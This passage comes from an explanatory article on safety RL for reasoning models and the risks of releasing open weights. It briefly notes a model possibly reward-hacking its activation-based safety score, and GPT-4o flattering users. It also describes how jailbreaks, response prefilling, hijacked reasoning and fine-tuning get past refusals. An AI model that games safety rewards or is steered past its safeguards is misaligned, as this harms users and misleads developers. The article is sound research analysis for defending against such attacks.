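In the other 98.4% of groups, every response is safe and earns the same reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. DeepSeek used groups of 16 for R1, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports the same group size for NVIDIA's largest model.

When a harmful response turns up in training, the correction is strong. In a group of 15 safe responses and one harmful one, the harmful response has an advantage of −3.87 and each safe response has +0.26. But if a prompt produces a harmful response once in 1,000 tries, a developer would have to sample about 3,000 responses to it for a 95% chance of seeing one. An attacker who sends the same prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response, and may need only one.

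This calculation is too pessimistic in that it treats each prompt separately. If a developer trains on 10,000 such prompts, about 160 of the groups will contain a failure, and correcting those may well fix similar failures elsewhere, because the same weights handle every prompt. Developers can also drop prompts that the model already answers correctly and look for ones it gets wrong, as Reflection did for Beam. Shared weights and prompt selection both help more with failures that resemble one another than with a failure limited to one kind of request.

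Attackers can also reword a request until the model fails often, instead of waiting for a rare failure. The model's 0.1% failure rate on the original wording is a poor guide to its rate on the new one. Training samples responses to the new wording only if the training prompts include it or something like it.

### Attacks missing from the training set

If refusals depend on the attacks in the training set, training should help more against familiar attacks than unfamiliar ones. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly good test of this. The researchers used GRPO to train three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and STAR-1, plus some mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters.

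| Test | Kind of request | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Direct requests | 41.2% | 0.0% |
| WildJailbreak | Disguised requests from a collection used in training | 44.4% | 4.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Prompts from an attacker model trained with RL | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| FORTRESS | Requests about security and public safety | 52.6% | 12.2% |
| Trotter | Attacks that exploit reasoning traces | 54.0% | 30.8% |
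| H-CoT | Attacks that hijack the reasoning | 100.0% | 96.0% |

GRPO almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests but barely changed how often H-CoT attacks succeeded. On the two smaller models, they still succeeded 94% and 96% of the time. Testing only with StrongREJECT would have made all three models look safe.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks from Jailbreak-R1 were also missing from the training set, yet they stopped working entirely. A likely reason is that those attacks disguise a harmful request, which a model can learn to recognise, whereas H-CoT supplies misleading reasoning. A model that has learned to recognise disguised requests may still follow reasoning that seems to be already under way.

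### Refusals that rest on the first words

In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training in chat models was shallow. As Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, summarise the argument, the training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes one after another. The chance of a harmful response is roughly

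P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Training can make this product very small by reducing only the first factor. An attacker who can write the opening removes that factor, leaving only the second, which may still be close to 1. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results fit this pattern closely.

Reinforcement learning may encourage shallow refusals. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, its sampled responses almost never start to comply and then stop, so it gets little training in how to recover once it has begun to comply.

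Reasoning models could in principle escape the problem because they can reconsider during their trace. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three models distilled from R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring how strongly each model's activations pointed in directions associated with refusal. This refusal signal was partly similar in the two kinds of model while they read a harmful request. At the first token of the response, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped in the reasoning models. The gap between them widened by 189% of the average signal strength in one pair and by only 20% in another.

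Yang and colleagues then made the models begin their reasoning with a single safety-related word. This cut harmful answers to StrongREJECT's direct requests from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. A specially trained token lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's rate further, to 2.2%. But WildJailbreak's prompts still worked 23.2% of the time, down from 50.8%, and over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 11.6%. The first token evidently matters a lot for direct requests and less for jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful.

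These distilled models never went through a safety RL stage. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared one of them with gpt-oss-20b, which did. For each model, they picked 32 prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning trace, cut the traces off after each sentence, and had the model complete each truncated trace ten times. In the distilled model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average harm scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually over the trace. This is encouraging for safety RL, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

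Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more pessimistic about whether reasoning improves safety. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace, and it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76–88% across four models, including gpt-oss-20b. Once a model had written a fifth of its trace, the outcome rarely changed. Some traces switched between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, but about three-quarters of these switches came when at least 95% of the possible endings already led to the same outcome.

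The two findings are compatible. The classifier is 88% accurate, so the trace could still determine the outcome on some prompts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected such prompts. Deciding early is reasonable for a plain request for a nerve agent, which needs no long deliberation. It becomes a fault when an attacker can cause the wrong early decision and the rest of the trace doesn't correct it.

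The end of the trace may be a second weak point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several partly safety-trained reasoning models, the intention to refuse lasted through the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the trace. The 2024 argument therefore needs some revision for reasoning models, because their refusals seem fragile at the start of both the reasoning and the answer.

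Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) achieved this by ordering pairs of safe and unsafe responses from easy to hard for preference optimisation. The method reduced the average success rate of five attacks by 16.5 percentage points. One of those attacks writes the start of the response, and two others adapt to the trained model. The models tested were ordinary chat models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would protect a long reasoning trace.

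### Recognising the danger too late

A model may also detect a danger and still give a harmful answer. In self-jailbreaking, for example, the model recognises the danger but then justifies complying anyway. In *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could detect danger after they had answered. They took requests to which Qwen3-8B and a distilled R1 model had just given harmful answers, showed each model the request and its own reasoning trace, and asked it to review the safety of both.

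The models recognised the risk in 44.79% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model and the set of requests. The 100% figure is based on a single prompt, because Qwen3-8B had failed on only 0.5% of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. The distilled model's results rest on more cases. It recognised the risk in 82% of the AdvBench requests it had answered, 70% of those from HEx-PHI and 87.5% of those from XSTest. The requests in these three sets are mostly direct. On WildJailbreak, it recognised the risk in only 45% of the about 1,000 harmful requests it had answered.

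When the model answered a harmful direct request, it usually recognized the risk on review, but it still missed more than half of the successful jailbreaks. Reminding it to check would not have stopped those. The rates may also overstate how well the models recognize risk, because asking for a safety review hints that something is wrong. Miao and colleagues counted only requests that had led to harmful answers, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

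Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a more balanced test, in which models had to sort safe answers from unsafe ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 48.4 before safety training with GRPO and 54.7 after, both below the 62.4 it would have got by guessing randomly. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 71.6 to 64.7, about the level of chance, while the 14-billion-parameter model rose slightly to 73.4. GRPO had made all three models much safer on the usual tests, so a model can learn to give safe answers without getting much better at telling which answers are safe.

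In response to their finding, Miao and colleagues trained models to write a short safety review between the trace and the answer, using supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. WildJailbreak's success rate fell from 49.9% to 17.8% on the distilled 8-billion-parameter model and from 32.5% to 1.5% on a 70-billion-parameter one, with little change in over-refusal. On Qwen3-32B it fell only from 35.4% to 27.1%. Many of the training prompts also came from WildJailbreak, so these results are weaker evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks.

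### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite mismatch, in which a model produces a harmful reasoning trace and then refuses. The paper calls this *superficial safety alignment*. Even though the model refuses, the trace may already contain part of what an attacker wants.

The table shows the harmful share of the reasoning and the harm score of the final answer on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The model tested was a distilled R1 with 8 billion parameters, under several existing defences.

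| Defence | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.690 | 0.450 |
| ReasoningShield | 0.583 | 0.410 |
| SafeChain | 0.561 | 0.253 |
| RealSafe | 0.207 | 0.000 |
| SafeKey | 0.087 | 0.000 |
| STAR | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| IPO | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| CRAFT | 0.051 | 0.001 |

With RealSafe, about a fifth of the reasoning was still harmful although every answer was safe. The other strong defences left a smaller remainder.

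CRAFT is Luo and colleagues' own method, and it uses reinforcement learning to reward what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. They first trained a small network to read the activations at the end of a trace and separate safe, unsafe and borderline reasoning. GRPO then rewarded three things: activations close to the safe region, a safe final answer, and agreement between the two. The agreement reward is

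R = 1 − |p_z − p_y|,

where p_z is the safety score of the activations and p_y that of the answer. If the reasoning scores 0.2 and the answer 0.9, the reward is only 0.3. If both score 0.1, the reward is 1, so this term would happily reward a model that was consistently harmful. The other two terms have to prevent that.

Luo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model whose training has settled at a local optimum can't have a large average gap between p_z and p_y. One assumption is that training can adjust the activations slightly without changing the answer. But the proof is about the score the small network assigns, and a model might learn activations that score as safe without reasoning more safely. This would be reward hacking in the activations, which nobody can easily read.

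On the second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, removing CRAFT's agreement reward raised the average harm score from 0.099 to 0.371, so the reward seems important. CRAFT also reduced harmful answers by an average of 85.9% under GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, two older, general-purpose automated attacks. An attacker who adapted to CRAFT might instead look for prompts that keep the activations in the safe region while the text becomes harmful.

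### Rewards that favour compliance

Safety training also competes with developers' other goals for a model. Safety was one of 15 areas in NVIDIA's main reinforcement learning stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra, alongside chat, instruction following and general usability. NVIDIA later trained a separate teacher model partly to follow strict formats and instructions that change mid-conversation.

Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with instructions that would be reasonable in another context. To refuse, the model must disobey those instructions, but most of its training has rewarded obedience. If the same internal tendency governs both obedience and refusal, training that makes a model more helpful will also make it easier to jailbreak, and training against jailbreaks will make it refuse harmless requests more often.

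Ri and colleagues applied nine published defences to four reasoning models and tested the resulting models on difficult harmful and harmless prompts. None of the defences lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any of the models. ThinkSafe, for instance, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. Training gpt-oss-20b with STAR-1 lowered its over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%.

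Resisting attacks doesn't have to conflict with answering harmless requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a GRPO scheme that gave no reward for refusing a harmless request. The model answered 99.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 95.6%, and attacks succeeded less often on all six tests. XSTest is fairly easy for these models, so a conflict might still appear on the harder prompts that Ri and colleagues used.

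The evidence that competing rewards *cause* jailbreaks is weaker. Establishing this would require varying the amount of instruction-following training while holding the safety training fixed, then attacking the resulting models, which none of these experiments did.

### Putting attackers into training

The natural response to models failing on unseen attacks is to generate attacks and train on them. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AdvSafe. An attacker model rewrote each of 1,000 harmful requests until DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an answer that scored above 8.5 out of 10 for harm. Before refusing, DeepSeek-V3.2 then had to explain the real purpose of each successful prompt, how that purpose was hidden and how to defend against the prompt. Other models learned from these explanations through supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement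 learning.

On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, AdvSafe reduced the average attack success rate on four fixed benchmarks from 66.7% to 6.7%. Training on the same 1,000 attacks with plain refusals reduced it only to 62.6%. This counts against a simple version of the coverage argument, since adding attacks to the training set did almost nothing unless the model also learned why they worked.

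Shen and colleagues also ran automated attacks on the trained model. Two adaptive searches, PAIR and TAP, each succeeded 1.25% of the time, down from 38.75% and 42.5% before training. These figures are hard to interpret because, before training, the model gave harmful help on 79.75% of HarmBench's requests without any added attack, about twice the rate reported for either search on the same collection. Either the two tests scored answers differently or the searches made the requests less effective.

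The attacker that had helped create the training data did much better than PAIR and TAP, though its success rate fell from 72.75% to 18%. This test was adaptive, but the model had, in effect, trained to resist that attacker. None of the reported attacks was designed to exploit AdvSafe's own weaknesses.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method, SInternal, trains a model to review the safety of its own answers before GRPO begins. The model first answers harmful and harmless prompts, including jailbreaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes a review of whether each answer is safe and why. The model then learns to write such reviews from about 6,000 examples. On the three models, H-CoT's success rate was 38–64% after SInternal and GRPO, compared with 94–96% after GRPO alone. On FORTRESS, the success rate was 3–11%, compared with 12–21%.

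SInternal improved the models' resistance to attacks outside its training data, and they still answered at least 94% of XSTest's harmless prompts. But every test used a fixed set of prompts, and the H-CoT attack worked more than a third of the time even on the best of the three models.

NVIDIA used its attacker and defender models only to generate training tasks on indirect prompt injection. The attacker, Nemotron 3 Super, rewrote each planted instruction until the defender, the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, followed it, and NVIDIA kept only the successful ones. One of Ultra's teacher models then learned to ignore these instructions. The tasks did not cover refusing harmful requests from users, and NVIDIA does not report attack success rates before and after training in its description of the method, so the method is not evidence that Ultra resists jailbreaks, adaptive or otherwise.

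Both AdvSafe and NVIDIA's method also found weaknesses in one model and used them to train another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found some evidence that this mismatch matters. When they trained two models on reviews of each other's answers instead of their own, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks was six points higher on both. An attacker that searches for the current model's mistakes throughout training would address the mismatch more directly, although the model could still overfit to that attacker.

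### What would count as real generalisation

A convincing test would keep whole families of attack out of the training data, not just individual prompts. After training, people not involved in it would attack the model with full knowledge of the method and a stated budget. They would need to put the same effort into attacking the untrained model and a version trained with ordinary GRPO, because a low success rate could otherwise be due to a weak attack rather than a strong defence. They should also send harmless requests written in the style of the attacks, to measure over-refusal.

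Test results should include how much effort a successful attack takes, as well as how often attacks succeed. After AdvSafe training, Shen and colleagues' attacker needed an average of 9.1 turns instead of 4.9, which is nearly twice as many, but automated attackers can easily take a few more turns. Davies reported a much larger rise in the expert time needed to attack some models. That would be far more persuasive if testers could show that the rise came from the trained weights and not from filters around them.

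## What changes when anyone can hold the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them without a provider's filters, and also controls several other things that a provider normally decides.

| What a person might control | Customer of a hosted service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | API customers can often write it; users of a chat website usually can't | Can write anything or leave it out |
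| Start of the response | Only if the provider allows it | Can write it every time |
| Sampling (how software picks each piece of text) | A few settings, within the provider's limits on use | Any method and any number of attempts |
| External filters | The provider decides | Can leave them out |
| Parameters | No access, or further training that the provider runs | Can change all of them |

API users sometimes get some of the control that comes with holding the weights. DeepSeek's API, for example, let FAR.AI's testers write the start of V4-Pro's responses. Some companies also let customers train a hosted model further, but the provider runs the training and can screen the training examples. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that customers can design examples to get past this screening. Even then, the provider has a record of what the customer submitted and can withdraw the trained model.

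Sampling less likely pieces of text more often makes responses more varied, which can give a rare harmful response more chances to appear. Someone who holds the weights can also make repeated attempts at less risk to themselves, since nobody monitors a private computer.

If a model still refuses after all this, as Kimi K3.1 Pro mostly did not, the holder can change its parameters.

### Why a release is permanent

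In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

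A developer who finds a flaw in a released model can publish a corrected version and take down the old one, and many users will switch. But someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old copy, so the correction mainly protects people who were unlikely to misuse the model.

Attackers also gain an advantage over time. A provider can block a new jailbreak after learning of it, but a jailbreak that someone discovers in 2028 will still work on weights from 2026.

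Casper and colleagues therefore recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and looks for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in late October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November. Moonshot therefore had less than two weeks to learn from customers, and may not have used the time for this.

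### Refusal and ability

Further training or direct editing of the weights can remove a model's refusals. Only one person has to do this, because they can then share the altered copy. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

What the model can do after that depends on its abilities. The chance that it gives usable harmful help is roughly

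c × a,

where c is the chance that it tries to help and a is the chance that its help is good enough to use if it does try. A safety RL stage lowers c. Suppose it reduces c to 0.001 in a model with an a of 0.8. The product is 0.0008, which is excellent, but it rises to 0.8 if someone removes the refusals completely. A model with an a of 0.01 would stay at or below 0.01 however willing it was, unless someone also taught it the missing skill.

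Safety RL makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't reduce the model's ability to carry them out. An attack success rate can be low because the model refuses or because it lacks the ability to help, so a test of refusals alone can't show how dangerous the model would be if it stopped refusing.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure directly how dangerous the model could become if someone altered it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier developers had tested the wrong version of their models. Those developers reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, but a determined attacker would alter the model first.

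There are good reasons to assume that an open-weight model's refusals will not last. Researchers have removed safeguards from many such models, and "uncensored" versions of existing models are easy to find online. Further training also reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability.

OpenAI simulated a skilled attacker who had good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It used its own reinforcement learning tools to train one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biology and another for cybersecurity.

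For biology, the training combined web browsing with specialist questions, practice finding errors in laboratory protocols, and examples that discouraged refusal. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. It could use a command line and the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that contained the solutions.

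The biology results show that refusals can hide a model's abilities from an evaluator. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. Some of the gain came from new skill, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser.

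The original model had never refused any of the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. Limited ability was the only protection, and it was enough to keep every model at 0% without hints in simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together.

The model failed at hacking mostly because it managed time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are general weaknesses of AI agents, and developers are working hard to fix them for commercial reasons. Later models could soon become much better at hacking without being trained for it.

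### The comparison with o3 and other open models

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed reasoning model it had judged below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. OpenAI concluded from these results that even the altered model stayed below High capability in both fields.

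Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun to treat another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The gap between "similar to o3" and the High threshold may therefore have been fairly small, at least in biology.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. It compared the model with DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but only in biology. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often by a small margin. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and was slightly ahead of R1-0528 on finding errors in protocols. On the outside tests it was around 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with a browser. Its clearest lead was on a new set of laboratory troubleshooting questions.

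OpenAI had not given the other models the same hostile training, so this comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model equaled or nearly equaled gpt-oss without alteration or browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They write that the findings "contributed to" the decision to release, in which OpenAI also considered possible misuse scenarios and the available safeguards.

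OpenAI acknowledges some limits to the study. Its training data was small, its agent software was simple, and most of its biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Another group might get better performance from the same weights. OpenAI estimated, for instance, that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts could be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but they would probably alert the owner of a live network.

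Judging releases by comparison with existing models also allows small increases to add up. If developers may publish anything up to two points better than the best open model, ten releases in a row could raise the best open model's score by 20 points without any of them breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

### Filtering the training data

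A developer that expects people to remove a model's refusals can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. OpenAI partly did this for gpt-oss by roughly halving the amount of several biological datasets in pretraining. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini whose refusals they had removed. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount of this data. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the filtering had no clear effect.

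That was a rough comparison between two different models, and halving is a mild intervention. A model trained on a fact 50 times instead of 100 may well learn it anyway. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested more thorough filtering of biological-threat material, with much better results. Its filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text, and they were more resistant than models with other defences under every attack but one. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it weakened some of the other defences.

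The training-data filter in *Deep Ignorance* needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. A company that wants its model to help biologists may not accept that loss.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when developers can remove most of a scientific field, and less well for narrow topics. It doesn't reliably produce simple habits such as refusing harmful requests, so it can't replace safety RL. They leave open whether it would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and O'Brien also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their survey's favourable view of filtering isn't an independent endorsement.

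Users can also supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks. *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answers. Circuit Breakers, the training method that failed against adaptive jailbreaks, helped prevent this, but fine-tuning could undo that protection. Filtering probably does more to stop novices, who wouldn't know which papers to look for, than experts, who would. Casper and colleagues say nobody has properly tested how much this difference matters for large models.

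### Training that resists further training

Other researchers try to protect a finished model. *Unlearning* methods aim to remove knowledge that a model already has, and *tamper-resistant training* aims to make later hostile training less effective. The strength of either can be written as

D = min n(a), over all methods of tampering a,

where n(a) is the number of training steps that method a needs to restore the dangerous behaviour. A defence that withstands 10,000 steps of one method but only 50 of another has a D of 50, because the attacker picks the method.

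| Protection | Hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and unlearning | Undone within dozens of steps |
| Tamper-resistant methods, in their developers' tests | Often withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples |
| The best such methods, in other researchers' tests | Withstood several hundred steps |
| Filtered pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* | Withstood up to 10,000 steps |

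The first three rows come from Casper and colleagues. The second and third are closer than they look, because one step usually covers many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples would take only about 312 steps. Other researchers have also broken defences that looked strong in their developers' tests, sometimes just by changing the attack's settings. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) described two leading defences as brittle against simple variations of fine-tuning.

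Even the largest figure in the table is a modest obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing time, though nobody knows how much harder. Defences that survive several rounds of training also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

A developer could still find such a defence worthwhile if it deterred casual misuse. But someone has to break it only once per model, since everyone else can download the result.

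### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied data filtering to a much more capable model, and to hacking instead of biology. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in both the general training data added after pretraining and the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed that material and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

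Moonshot then compared the released model with a build that had kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for two other open models.

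| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

This comparison is useful because few developers publish results with and without a safety measure. The filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still solved four in five tasks and kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

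Allowing three attempts may also hide some of the filter's effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 42% per attempt. That difference could matter against a live target, where failed attempts attract attention, but it matters less to someone working on a private copy of the software, who can try again.

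Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute later ran its own tests, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks, the released model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The institute did not test the unfiltered build, so its result doesn't measure the filter's effect, but it confirms that the released model still had a great deal of hacking ability.

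Fine-tuning can probably restore at least part of the rest, though there seems to be no public test of this. The model kept its general programming skill, plenty of security material is public, and the unfiltered build shows that the same model can learn more from such material. The poor results of OpenAI's cybersecurity training are only weak evidence that fine-tuning would fail, since gpt-oss's general weakness as an agent held it back.

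A model's size offers some protection for now. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, which would take up almost three terabytes even at one byte each. Few individuals could train a model that large, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could, and might then share or leak the result.

### Who should add the safeguards

Developers who release open weights generally expect deployers to make the model safe for their own use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and DeepSeek did with R1. This is often reasonable, because a bank's customer service assistant needs different filters from a tool for toxicologists, and the deployer knows its users better than the developer does.

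Advising deployers to add a filter works when the deployer and the misuser are different people. If a company runs an open model for the public, its filter can stop a customer who wants help with a fraud. But a fraudster who runs the model at home is the deployer, so the advice is useless. Casper and colleagues write that filters are valuable to release alongside open weights but "trivial" for anyone with the model to disable.

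Altered open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for misuse, because several developers in different countries may have changed the model in turn.

Open weights also have benefits that strengthen the case for releasing them despite the potential for misuse. People can run an open model on private data without sending it to a provider, adapt it to a language or task that no company cares about, and study its internal workings. Much of the research on safety RL, including most of the experiments on reasoning traces, would have been impossible without open weights. Open release also keeps a few companies from controlling who may use a powerful technology.

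Moonshot makes a similar argument about hacking, saying that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne. Defenders may also need a model that doesn't refuse to discuss an exploit. This is a serious point, but it doesn't establish whether defenders or attackers gain more. Defenders have to find many flaws, fix them and install the patches, while an attacker may need only one flaw they missed.

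Developers also have commercial motives for releasing weights. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access after other companies start hosting its models. A developer can therefore earn money from a release while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse, which is a reason not to let developers alone judge the risk.

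Moonshot's rule is that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the filter also brought the model below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered build would have beaten.

A closed model gives an attacker less help than an open model of the same ability. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of American closed models to measure what they could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An open model that matches the measured ability gives attackers that level of ability without safeguards for the first time. OpenAI's comparison with other open models accounted for this difference, but Moonshot's rule does not account for it.

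The delay between closed and open models still gives defenders some time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in offensive cyber work, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The later results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest the gap has since stayed about the same. A few months may be enough to patch a browser used by billions of people, but probably not the control software of a water plant.

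Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers while users run the rest. This would preserve some control, but it would slow the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues treat such schemes as possible steps before a full release rather than substitutes for one, because the weights aren't really open if users can't run the whole model independently.
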